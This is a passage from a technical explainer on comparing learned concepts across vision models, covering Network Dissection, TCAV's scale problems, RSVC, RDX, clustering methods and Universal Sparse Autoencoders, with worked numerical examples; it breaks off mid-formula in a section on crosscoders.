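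A ResNet-50 was compared with the transformers by the categories of their labelled units. In both architectures, the categories shifted from colours in early layers to objects in late ones. In the middle layers, there was more emphasis on textures in the ResNet and on objects and natural things in the transformers. Counts would have been harder to interpret because the number of labelled units in the ResNet's layers ranged from 32 to 893.

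*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) keeps Network Dissection's scoring but applies it to directions learned from the activations of EfficientNet and Inception-v3, rather than to single units. It reports the number of detectors and of unique labels per Broden category, with the same 0.04 cut-off. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the original method to a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) and a ViT-B/16 transformer. The results varied a lot between the three models and were most stable for the transformer.

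A high count also does not mean that people understand the network well. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that people understood the units of ConvNeXt and a vision transformer less well than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues criticise Network Dissection for treating a match with Broden as interpretability. They extracted concepts from six vision transformers with SAEs, showed people examples of each concept, and asked them to click where it would appear in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labels, about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for DINOv2. Yet in the study by Dorszewski and colleagues, DINOv2's units fitted their labels best. One result concerns single units and the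 other SAE directions, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that fitting a word list and being understandable to people are different properties.

### How TCAV tests whether a concept matters

A unit that detects stripes need not affect the decision. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV to test this. To test whether "striped" matters to a zebra classifier, one proceeds as follows:

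1. Collect images of striped things and random images, and record the activations of one layer for both. In one of the paper's tests, 30 images per concept were enough.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra image, calculate how fast the zebra score h rises as the activations a move along v. This is the directional derivative S = ∇h(a) · v.
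4. Report the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

### Why two networks' TCAV scores are not on one scale

A TCAV score of 0.9 in one network and 0.7 in another does not show that the concept matters more in the network with 0.9. One reason is that the score uses only the sign of S. Suppose that four zebra images give these values:

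| Network | S for each image | Average S | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.5, 0.9, −0.1 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, −1.8 | −0.44 | 0.75 |

The two networks' scores are equal, although on average a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in network A and lowers it in network B. Three of B's four values are so close to zero that a slightly different vector could reverse their signs. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that more example images make the vector more stable, but the sign for a neutral concept remains random. Its variant replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a value near zero counts as about one half.

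Comparing the average S instead would not solve the problem, because its size depends on the arbitrary scale of the layer's activations. Multiplying those activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes every S a tenth as large. One setting of α-TCAV avoids this by estimating the probability that S is positive. This probability can be compared between networks, but it does not measure how strongly a concept affects the output.

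The TCAV score also depends on the layer's position. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove that if everything after the layer amounts to a weighted sum plus a constant, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The gradient is then the same for every image, so S is too. For example, the small zebra detector from the first section had a score of 3 × unit 2 − unit 3, and the direction for "striped" was (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). S is therefore 3 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 7/3 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1.

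ResNet, Inception and DenseNet all end with an average over positions followed by a single layer that computes the class scores, so a single run of TCAV at their last convolutional layer gives a score of either 0 or 1. VGG-16 has three further layers after its convolutional ones, with ReLU between them, so its score can fall between 0 and 1. The difference between a ResNet's 1.0 and a VGG's 0.8 may therefore come only from the layers after the one tested. Averaging over repeated runs can also give the ResNet an intermediate score, but that score measures how often the concept vector's effect on the class score changes sign between runs.

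Scores also change from layer to layer within one network. *GCAV* (2025) found large fluctuations in GoogLeNet, including a layer where every tested concept scored high for "zebra". It also found that some architectures are more consistent across layers than others. Aslam and colleagues report better agreement near the output when they compute the concept vector more stably. For up to four layers before the last one, agreement was mostly above 0.75. They measure agreement as one minus the average difference in score, so a value of 0.75 means that two layers' scores differ by 0.25 on average.

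Finally, the "striped" vector may not represent quite the same thing in both networks. If most of the striped examples are black and white, it may partly represent contrast, and to a different degree in each network. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a positive score may come from a concept entangled with another in this way, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes the same objection.

### What can still be compared

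The linear classifier in step 2 is a linear probe, so its accuracy on new images shows how well a concept can be decoded. This accuracy can be compared across networks if the images are the same and the analyst allows for differences in layer width. Kim and colleagues found that colours could be decoded accurately throughout a network, while objects became easier to decode in higher layers.

The order of concepts within each network is a safer basis for comparing what the networks use. If "striped" scores above "dotted" for zebras at several layers of one network and below it at several layers of the other, the difference does not depend on a common scale. This comparison fails at layers where all scores are 0 or 1, because most concepts will be tied.

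Kim and colleagues tested TCAV scores against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written in the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on the caption should do badly on pictures without one. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and TCAV ranked the picture above the caption in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture both rose as the training captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that TCAV can track a real difference between networks, but the experiment varied the captions, not the networks' size or architecture.

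### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

A fixed vocabulary lets researchers test every model for the same concepts. If a layer has no detector for "wheel", that is a test result, whereas "wheel" might be missing from a list of extracted concepts because the algorithm merged it with "car". Researchers can also test a new model years later without retesting the old ones, as long as the images and thresholds stay the same.

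This method doesn't count concepts outside the list. If two networks each represent 100 concepts, and the list contains 80 of one network's and 50 of the other's, the counts will be 80 and 50. Omissions would do little harm to a comparison if they affected all networks equally, but there is no reason to expect that.

A fixed list can miss more of one model's concepts than another's, and activities are a likely example. In the late layers of CLIP, Dorszewski and colleagues gave about a quarter of the labelled units activity words such as "golf", "fishing" or "cooking". The share was smaller in the other transformers, perhaps because CLIP learned from captions, which often describe what people are doing. Broden has no category for activities, so a count based on it would miss many of these units or label them as an object or scene that often occurs with the activity. This would affect CLIP's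 results more than those of the other transformers.

A longer list reduces the problem but does not remove it. Only 1,450 of the 20,000 words became labels in any of the models, so the length of the list was probably not the main limit. A single word cannot express a concept such as "dark object against a bright sky", and a unit that detects it will get a poor label or none.

### Expert rules applied to 12 networks

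A vocabulary can also come with rules that connect its concepts to the classes. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) proposes FLUENT, a system that explains a classification by choosing among expert-written rules. In the paper's bee dataset, bumble bees and "hairy leg bees" both have fuzzy bodies, but only hairy leg bees have dense hair on their hind legs.

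FLUENT trains a classifier for the classes and a linear probe for each concept on a pretrained network's activations, then measures how often each is wrong. To explain an image, it scores each rule by how probable the predicted class and concepts would be if that rule applied, and selects the rule with the highest score.

Suppose that the classifier predicts "bumble bee", but the probes find both a fuzzy body and dense hair on the legs. The probes are right 85 per cent of the time, and each concept is present in half of the images. The two rules agree about the fuzzy body, so only the class and the leg hair matter:

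| Classifier | Score for the bumble bee rule | Score for the hairy leg rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good: predicts "bumble bee" for 90% of bumble bees and 5% of hairy leg bees | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 | 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.043 |
| Poor: 60% and 30% | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.090 | 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 |

With the poor classifier, FLUENT selects a rule for a class that the classifier did not predict. The calculation does not depend on how the classifier reached its prediction, and Mirhaji and colleagues state that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal reasoning.

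This also means that the same rules can be applied to any network. Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 networks, both convolutional and transformer. One of their two datasets consists of artificial images with 16 possible patterns, three classes and two rules per class, so the correct rule is known for every image. Five of the 12 gave these results:

| Network | Class correct | Concepts correct | Rule correct | Class implied by the rule correct |
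|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 85.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, fine-tuned on labels | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, self-supervised only | 94.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 94.0% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 99.7% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 97.7% | 79.4% | 75.0% | 97.7% |

With ResNet-50, the selected rule disagreed with the classifier about the class for two thirds of the images, and in those cases the rule was usually right. Rules that so often contradict the classifier's decisions cannot describe how it made them. On the bee photographs, the rules did worse than the classifier for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points.

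The opposite happened with the self-supervised ConvNeXt, whose classifier was right for 94.7 per cent of the images while the probes for the concepts that define the classes were barely better than guessing. The experiment did not rule out that the classifier used something else, such as the background. The concepts may also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or that it needs more examples to learn, since each probe had 1,000 training images and the classifier had 15,000. However, increasing the probes' training images from 200 to 1,000 raised their average accuracy only from 54.9 to 56.9 per cent.

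The column for concepts is the most useful for comparing models, because the concepts, images and kind of probe were the same for every network. The differences still need caution. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two ResNets that Mirhaji and colleagues checked had lost their original batch normalisation statistics, which may have changed their activations. The bee results are even weaker evidence, because all 600 test images were also used to estimate the classifier's error rates.

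## Extracting concepts from each model and matching them

An analyst can avoid the limits of a fixed list by extracting concepts from each network's own activations. The two sets of concepts are then hard to compare because their directions lie in different spaces. The last layer before the output has 512 units in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in a ResNet-50, so a direction is a list of 512 weights in one network and 2,048 in the other, and the angle between them is undefined. Directions from networks of equal width can't be compared directly either, because unit 7 in one network has no connection with unit 7 in the other unless one network is a copy of the other.

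However, the two networks can process the same images. If a concept in one network responds to the same images, and to the same degree, as a concept in the other, the two concepts carry the same information about those images. Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC), the method with the "bluejay tail" example, compares concepts this way.

### How RSVC compares two networks

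Kondapaneni and colleagues apply RSVC to one class at a time. For "barbell", the procedure is as follows:

1. For each network, take 100 images that it classified as barbells, rightly or wrongly. Cut each image into 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 × 64 pixels, enlarge the patches to the network's input size and record the activations of one layer.
2. Factorise these activations as A ≈ UW with k = 10, which gives ten concepts. The coefficients in U cannot be negative. For ResNets, W cannot be negative either, but for transformers it can, because their activations can be negative.
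3. Pool the patches from both networks and recompute each network's activations and coefficients on the pooled set, keeping its W fixed. This step is necessary because the two networks may have classified different images as barbells.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the coefficients of each concept in network 1 from the activations of network 2. Then do the same in the other direction.
5. On new images, calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual coefficients. This is the concept's similarity score, which can range from −1 to 1.

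For one concept with coefficients u₁, the regression in step 4 looks for weights w, one for each unit of network 2, that minimise

(1/n) Σ(A₂w − u₁)² + λ‖w‖₁

The penalty, with λ = 0.1, sets many weights to zero, so the prediction relies on relatively few units. Kondapaneni and colleagues fit the regression five times on different parts of the training images and average the weights.

It would be simpler to correlate the coefficients of the two networks' concepts directly and pair each concept with its best match. This goes wrong when the dictionaries divide the same information differently. Suppose that network A has separate concepts for a dog's ears and snout, while network B has one concept for both:

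| Patch shows | "Ear" in A | "Snout" in A | "Head" in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear and snout | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ear only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Snout only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Head" has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of "ear" and "snout", so direct matching suggests that A represents heads imperfectly. A regression can add the two and predict "head" exactly. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore treat the best direct match as a noisy lower bound on similarity. In all four of their comparisons, the regression usually gave a higher score. They use direct matching only for a quick comparison of many layers.

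A high regression score shows that the other network's activations contain the information, but not that its explanation has a matching concept. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) separates these two properties. Translation means that one network's representation can be mapped to the other's through their dictionaries, and concept consistency means that the concepts match one to one. In tests on three vision transformers, SAEs trained for translation scored 0.73 on translation but 0.22 on consistency. SAEs trained for consistency scored 0.60 on consistency but 0.14 on translation, about the same as SAEs trained without alignment. RSVC's regression is closer to a test of translation, since it may combine any of the other network's units.

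### The baseline and the replacement test

A low score can also mean that a concept is hard to predict linearly from any activations. RSVC checks this by also predicting each concept from its own network's activations. Suppose network 2's activations predict a concept from network 1 with a correlation of 0.50. If network 1's own activations give only 0.55, the concept is poor evidence of a difference between the networks, whereas 0.95 would indicate a real gap. Overall, scores were much higher within networks than between them, but some of the transformers had important concepts that were hard to predict even from their own activations.

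The drop in correlation may also come from images on which the concept makes no difference to the output. Kondapaneni and colleagues test for this by replacing one concept at a time. They overwrite that concept's column in network 1's coefficients U₁ with the values predicted from network 2, rebuild the activations by multiplying by W₁, and pass them to network 1's final classifier. They then repeat this with the values predicted from network 1's own activations and compare the two results to remove the error that comes from the regression itself.

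As the similarity of a concept fell, the rebuilt activations moved further from the baseline. The class probabilities changed only if the concept was important, where importance is the gradient of the output averaged as the concept's coefficient goes from zero to its actual value. The predicted class depended on both similarity and importance. The test connects a difference in representation to a difference in output, but only in the network that the concept came from. It does not show how network 2 classifies the same images without the concept.

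### What RSVC found

Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on photographs of North American birds to check whether the method finds a known difference. In the first network's training pictures, a small pink square appeared on 70 per cent of the common eiders, a kind of duck, so it helped to identify them. In the second network's, the square appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it did not help to identify any of them. The first network had a concept for the pink square, and the second network's activations predicted it with a similarity near zero. Two other eider concepts, for black and white plumage and for a background of water, still had high similarity. This is convincing evidence that RSVC can find a concept exclusive to one network without marking everything else as different. It is an easy case, though, because the networks had the same architecture and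 the square looked like nothing else in the pictures.

The main experiments compared the last layer before the output in four pairs of networks:

| Pair | What differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | Size | 70.6% and 79.8% |
| ViT-S and ViT-L (small and large vision transformers) | Size | 81.3% and 85.8% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | Architecture | 79.8% and 81.3% |
| DINO and MAE | Self-supervised pretraining method | 71.2% each, on birds |

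The third pair appears to differ in training data as well as architecture. Judging by the checkpoint names, the transformers were first trained on ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the ImageNet dataset used for the ResNets.

Most concepts had medium or high similarity, with most scores above 0.6. The ResNets also had a long tail of concepts with low similarity and low importance. In every pair except DINO and MAE, a few concepts were important to one network but predicted poorly by the other. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the difference in behaviour to the combined effect of many concepts with medium similarity and medium importance, rather than to these few. A list of exclusive concepts would miss this effect.

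One of the dissimilar concepts in ResNet-50 responded to hands lifting a barbell. The prediction from ViT-S was too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures with people. These errors suggest that ViT-S represents gym equipment but has no separate feature for hands lifting it. Comparing the errors is more informative than comparing the images with the highest coefficients, because the two networks may agree on those images and disagree on the rest.

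The number of dissimilar concepts depends on the settings. Raising k from 10 to 20 reduced the reconstruction error but disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar concepts, and a stronger penalty in the regression lowered the similarity scores. RSVC cannot show that one network has more concepts than another, because it extracts ten per class from both.

### Why the direction of prediction matters

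One might expect a small network's concepts to be a subset of a large network's. If so, the large network's activations should predict all of the small network's concepts, but the small network's activations should not predict all of the large network's.

| Large predicts small | Small predicts large | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Well | Neither has exclusive concepts |
| Well | Badly for some concepts | Consistent with a subset |
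| Badly for some concepts | Badly for some concepts | Each has exclusive concepts |
| Badly for some concepts | Well | The small network has concepts that the large one lacks |

A symmetric score such as CKA cannot distinguish these cases. Averaging the scores from the two directions has the same problem, since 0.9 and 0.6 have the same average as 0.75 and 0.75.

The published examples of dissimilar concepts include both directions between architectures, but only one direction between sizes:

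| Predicting network | Network with the concept | Concept | Prediction too high for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Rugby player's arms together with the ball | Close-ups of balls; players' legs |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Volleyball players, with hands near the net | Nets; balls high in the air |
| ViT-S | ViT-L | Whale lying level at the surface | Whales raising their heads or tails |
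| ResNet-50 | ViT-S | Strawberries among other fruit | Strawberries alone |
| ViT-S | ResNet-50 | Hands lifting a barbell | Weight plates |
| MAE | DINO | Blue jay's tail | Unrelated images |

These examples show that a larger network can have concepts that a smaller one does not represent well. They do not show that the smaller network's concepts are a subset of the larger one's, which would also require the larger networks to predict the smaller networks' concepts without such failures. The larger network also does not make finer distinctions in every example. ViT-L separates calm whales from active ones where ViT-S mixes them, but ResNet-50's rugby concept combines arms and ball, while ResNet-18 appears to represent the players' legs separately from the ball.

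Kondapaneni and colleagues discuss averages by direction only for DINO and MAE, where the similarity was 0.80 in both directions. Two copies of DINO that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning reached 0.89. Much of the shortfall from 1 would therefore exist even without a difference in pretraining. DINO and MAE have the same size and architecture, so the result is not evidence about the effect of size or architecture.

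Kondapaneni and colleagues came closer to testing the subset idea by training one ResNet-18 on bird photographs and another on the same birds plus photographs of cars. Dissimilarity increased in both directions. If the second network had only added car concepts to the bird concepts, it should have become harder to predict the second network's concepts from the first's, but not the reverse. The network trained on both had concepts for particular car models, such as the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang. The network trained only on birds had cruder ones, such as a car of a certain orange, along with bird concepts that were hard to interpret. Adding cars to the training data therefore changed existing concepts as well as adding new ones. Making a network larger might do the same, although this experiment did not vary size.

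### How a wider layer can predict better

A larger network's last layer usually has more units, so a regression from it has more inputs. The extra inputs can produce the asymmetry that the subset idea predicts even if both networks represent the same concepts.

One cause is chance fitting, which also affects linear probes. With d unrelated units and n patches, an ordinary regression explains about d/(n − 1) of the variance in the patches used for fitting. With 3,200 patches, the most that RSVC uses per class, 512 units give a correlation of about 0.40 and 2,048 units give about 0.80. RSVC removes this advantage of having more units by testing on new images.

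Another cause survives that test. Suppose that one unit in 128 carries the concept plus independent noise with four times the concept's variance. The 512-unit layer then has 4 such units and the 2,048-unit layer has 16. Averaging m of them gives a correlation of

r = 1 / √(1 + 4/m)

which is 0.71 for m = 4 and 0.89 for m = 16. The wider layer predicts the concept better on new images because it has more noisy copies of it. In this sense the concept is more accurately decodable from the wider layer, but the narrower layer does not lack it.

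| Case | 512 units | 2,048 units |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated units, patches used for fitting | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated units, new patches | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies, new patches | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Noisy copies, new patches, 512 units drawn at random from each layer | 0.71 | About 0.71 |

For the control in the last row, the analyst randomly draws as many units from the wide layer as the narrow one has, repeats the regression over several draws, and reports the average next to the result for the full layer. If the asymmetry remains, the number of units is unlikely to be its cause. If it disappears, the result is ambiguous, since a random draw may also omit units that carry a real exclusive concept. An untrained network of the same architecture and width provides a further check, because whatever its activations can predict does not depend on training.

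RSVC's penalty limits how many units each prediction uses, but Kondapaneni and colleagues describe no correction for width. ResNet-50's last layer is four times as wide as ResNet-18's, and ViT-L's is almost three times as wide as ViT-S's. A finding that the larger network predicts the smaller one's concepts better would therefore support the subset idea only if it held after correcting for width.

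### Finding differences without a dictionary

RSVC looks for differences only after it has extracted each network's concepts separately. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, argue that this often produces partially overlapping concepts that are hard to interpret. Their later method, RDX, searches directly for groups of images that are close together in one network and far apart in the other. To find what is distinctive about network A compared with network B, it works as follows:

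1. Run the same images through both networks. For each image, rank all the others by how close their activations are, so that the nearest has rank 1.
2. For each pair of images, compare the rank in A with the rank in B: G = tanh(γ × (rank in A − rank in B) / the smaller of the two ranks).
3. Cluster the images so that pairs with strongly negative G tend to fall into the same group.
4. Discard the group with the weakest differences. From each of the others, show a grid of 9 to 25 images.

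Dividing by the smaller rank makes differences between near neighbours count most. A pair with rank 1 in A and 101 in B gives −100/1 = −100, while a pair with ranks 500 and 600 gives −100/500 = −0.2. With γ = 0.1, the values of G are about −1 and −0.02. Using ranks also makes the result independent of the scale of the activations, and RDX does not use a regression, in which a wider layer could have more inputs. Like RSVC, RDX is directional, so the analyst has to run it both ways.

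RDX did well where the difference between models was known. In one test, Kondapaneni and colleagues took a small network trained to recognise the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, and compared it after one pass through the data (94 per cent accuracy) and after five (98 per cent). Non-negative factorisation and k-means clustering produced almost the same pictures for both versions, and an SAE's pictures even suggested that the weaker version separated the digits better. RDX showed unusual 3s, 5s and 8s that only the weaker version placed close together. Factorisation missed them because the two versions differed mainly on ambiguous digits with small concept coefficients, and the usual display shows only the images with the largest coefficients.

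Another test used a model that scores bird photographs on 112 named concepts. After the researchers deleted the score for "spotted wing", RDX showed groups that mixed spotted and unspotted wings. Factorisation produced groups that were unrelated to spots and indistinguishable between the two versions of the model.

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared the methods by counting how often two images in the same grid were closer in the network being explained than in the other. RDX scored highest throughout. The measure favours RDX because RDX selects its grids by almost the same criterion, while the other methods are designed to explain one network at a time. The comparison did not include RSVC's regression, so these results do not show that RDX is better than RSVC at finding exclusive concepts.

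RDX can also detect a difference in how two networks arrange information that both of them have. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on species photographs, using pictures of four kinds of maple. RDX found a group of maples in autumn colours that were close together only in CLIP. It no longer found this group after they linearly transformed the fine-tuned network's activations to make them as similar as possible to CLIP's, as measured by CKA. Both networks could represent autumn maples, but the fine-tuned one gave autumn colour less weight.

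The differences that remained after alignment were more substantial. In the fine-tuned network's five grids, 43 of the 45 images belonged to the most common species in their grid, compared with 25 of 45 in CLIP's. This fits the purpose of the fine-tuning. A linear probe for species was also more accurate on the fine-tuned network, at 79.6 per cent against 75.2 per cent, but only some of the grids corresponded to differences in the probes' predictions. RDX has no equivalent of the replacement test, so it cannot show whether a network uses the distinctions RDX finds.

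### Comparing concepts as groups of images

RSVC assumes that each concept is a direction. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2025) instead defines a concept as a region of activation space, which may be curved, and uses clustering to find these regions. If "dog seen from the side" gradually changes into "dog seen from the front" along a curve, a single region can cover the curve, while a linear method may need several directions. In a sanity check, this definition worked better than linear alternatives for comparing representations.

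*Beyond Scalars* measures agreement with a generalised form of the Rand index. The basic index is the share of input pairs that two groupings treat alike, either by putting both inputs in one group or by separating them. Suppose network A puts two zebra patches in one group and two horse patches in another, while network B puts all four together. The networks agree on two of the six pairs, so the basic index is 0.33. *Beyond Scalars* also breaks its generalised index down into contributions from pairs of concepts to show which concepts two networks share.

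The index is also 0.33 when the networks are swapped, so the total cannot be used to test whether one network's concepts are a subset of the other's. In this example, the breakdown would still show that two of A's concepts overlap with one of B's. This is useful, but it describes only how the patches are grouped. A regression might still separate zebras from horses in B if they lie at opposite ends of the same region.

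Vielhaben and colleagues applied the method to four vision transformers trained with different amounts of supervision, and found that models with more supervision tended to show less semantic organisation. This is another reason to keep the training objective fixed when comparing models by size or architecture.

### Which method to use

RSVC is the best of the three for testing whether a small network's concepts are a subset of a large one's, if the analyst controls for layer width. It measures how well each network's concepts can be predicted from the other's, and its replacement test checks whether a poorly predicted concept affects the output. But it is slow. Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 20 hours on one graphics card, with more than half of that time spent calculating concept importance.

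RDX is the better choice when two networks are so similar that their dictionaries look the same, as with successive checkpoints or a model and its fine-tuned copy. It needs no training and suits a small set of images from easily confused classes. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of images, and Kondapaneni and colleagues have not tried it on more than about 5,000. RDX also splits graded properties, such as roundness, into separate groups.

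The clustering method of Vielhaben and colleagues is better suited to describing which concepts several networks share, especially if there is reason to doubt that the concepts are linear. Disagreements between this method and RSVC may also be informative. If RSVC can recover a concept that has no matching cluster, the concept is decodable but is not a prominent part of the network's organisation.

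All three compare networks in pairs, which becomes laborious for large collections. Ten networks make 45 pairs, so RSVC needs 90 regressions per class, counting both directions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) identifies the same obstacle for methods that work in each model's own activation space, where comparing many models requires aligning the spaces and matching concepts across thousands of features.

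## Learning one set of concepts for several models

Joint training avoids the need to match concepts pair by pair. The analyst trains a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of all the networks, so each dictionary entry is meant to stand for the same concept in every network. However, the training objective favors agreement between the networks, so some of the agreement in the result may come from the method. Some versions also produce the opposite error, in which a concept shared by two networks appears to be exclusive to one.

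### Training a Universal SAE

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary for three vision transformers. DINOv2 had learned without labels, SigLIP had learned by matching images with captions, and the third, called ViT, had learned from ImageNet labels.

Each network i keeps its own encoder Eᵢ and its own dictionary Wᵢ. Only the concept coefficients U are common to all. Row 12 of W₁ and row 12 of W₂ are therefore different directions for what should be the same concept. A training step works as follows:

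1. Pick one network i at random and take its activations Aᵢ for a batch of images.
2. Encode them as U = TopK((Aᵢ − bᵢ)Eᵢ), which keeps only the K largest coefficients for each image patch.
3. Use these coefficients to rebuild the activations of every network j, including i itself: Âⱼ = UWⱼ.
4. Add up the errors: L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − UWⱼ‖.
5. Adjust Eᵢ and Wᵢ to reduce L, and leave the other encoders and dictionaries as they are.

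If DINOv2's encoder gives a patch with a dog's face a coefficient of 3 for entry 12, SigLIP's dictionary adds three times its own row 12 to the rebuilt SigLIP activations. That reduces the error only if SigLIP's row 12 also represents something in the patch, so training pushes the encoders to use the same entry for the same content. Encoding every network at every step would need too much memory, and training on one random pair at a time converged slowly.

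The dictionary had 6,144 entries, eight times the width of the widest layer, and the activations came from each model's last layer. With each model's own encoder, the shared dictionary explained 77 per cent of the variance in DINOv2's activations, 61 per cent in SigLIP's and 59 per cent in ViT's, compared with about 80, 70 and 70 per cent for SAEs trained on one model each. Coefficients from one model's encoder also explained some of the variance in each of the other models, so the entries carry common information.

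### Firing entropy and co-firing

The networks need not all use every entry of a shared dictionary. An entry "fires" in a network when the coefficient from that network's own encoder exceeds a threshold. Firing entropy measures how evenly the firings of an entry are spread over M networks. If pᵢ is the share of the firings that occur in network i, then

FE = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

FE is 1 if the entry fires equally often in all the networks and 0 if it fires in only one. The co-firing proportion takes account of where the entry fires:

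CFPᵢ = (patches on which it fires in all networks) / (patches on which it fires in network i)

Suppose a "fence" entry fires on 600 patches in network A, 300 in B and 100 in C. On 80 patches, it fires in all three. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the firing entropy is (0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230) / 1.099 = 0.82. The co-firing proportions are 80/600 = 0.13 for A, 80/300 = 0.27 for B and 80/100 = 0.80 for C. When the entry fires in C, it usually fires in the others too, but it also fires in A on many patches where it does not fire in C.

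| Entry | Firings in A, B, C | In all three | Firing entropy | Co-firing proportion in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fence" | 600, 300, 100 | 80 | 0.82 | 0.13, 0.27, 0.80 |
| Mostly the same patches | 300, 300, 300 | 240 | 1.00 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Different patches | 300, 300, 300 | 0 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Two networks only | 450, 450, 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0, undefined |

An entry that fires on different patches in each network has the maximum entropy, even though the networks don't agree on where it fires. Co-firing misses concepts shared by only some of the networks, since it is zero for a concept that two of the three share perfectly.

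### What the three vision models shared

The distribution of firing entropy peaked near 1, with more than 1,000 of the 6,144 entries at that peak. A second peak, at around 0.6, was close to the value for an entry that two networks use equally and the third never uses. Few entries had an entropy below 0.2.

Joint firing was less common than one might expect from these entropies. For roughly the 100 most important entries, 50 to 80 per cent of firings were joint, and the proportion declined gradually after that. The average was 27 per cent for DINOv2, 34 per cent for SigLIP and 33 per cent for ViT. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2, but the measure cannot show this because it counts only firings in all three networks. Each entry has the same number of joint firings in every network, so a lower proportion for DINOv2 means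 only that the entry fires more often there.

The number of joint firings had a correlation of 0.63 with importance across all entries, and of 0.89 among entries with at least 1,000 joint firings. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But they measure importance by an entry's contribution to the rebuilt activations. They multiply the entry's dictionary row by its average coefficient and take the squared length of the result. If one entry fires on 20 per cent of patches and another equally strong one on 10 per cent, the more frequent entry has twice the average coefficient and four times the importance. It also has more chances to fire jointly. Some of the correlation therefore comes from frequency alone, and the correlation doesn't show that the models' outputs depend more on shared concepts.

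The low-entropy entries are more informative about how the models differ. Some fired only for DINOv2 and responded to perspective and depth:

- lines converging on a vanishing point
- scenes seen at an angle from the left or the right
- groups of objects at different distances
- ground sloping uphill
- corners and top faces of box-like objects

Thasarathan and colleagues attribute the entries that fired mainly for DINOv2, such as those for vanishing points, to its training, which rewards consistent representations of different crops of an image. Entries that fired mainly for SigLIP responded to both a thing and its written name, such as star shapes and the printed word "star", which fits SigLIP's training on captions. These explanations are plausible, but no probe tested whether the other models' activations also contained this information. SigLIP might represent vanishing points through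 a combination of other entries, or in the 39 per cent of variance that the dictionary left unexplained.

Joint training also produced a different dictionary from separate training. Thasarathan and colleagues matched the entries one to one and counted a pair as the same concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. For SigLIP, 23 per cent of the joint entries also appeared in the model's separately trained SAE, compared with 26 per cent for DINOv2, 38 per cent for ViT and 0 per cent for random directions. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that joint training may find concepts that separate training misses. A second SAE trained separately on the same model would be a better baseline than random directions, because even SAEs that differ only in their random seed disagree on most entries (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026, *SharedSAE*). The models also rank differently by average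 similarity among the 1,000 entries with the most joint firings, where DINOv2 scored highest (0.65), followed by ViT (0.52) and SigLIP (0.40).

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder also has one dictionary per model and a common set of coefficients, but it computes the coefficients from both models' activations at once:

u = TopK((a₁E₁ + a₂E₂) / 2)

Because there is only one set of coefficients, one cannot check in which model an entry fires. Instead, one compares the lengths of its two directions, w₁ and w₂. The relative decoder norm is

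r = ‖w₁‖ / (‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖)

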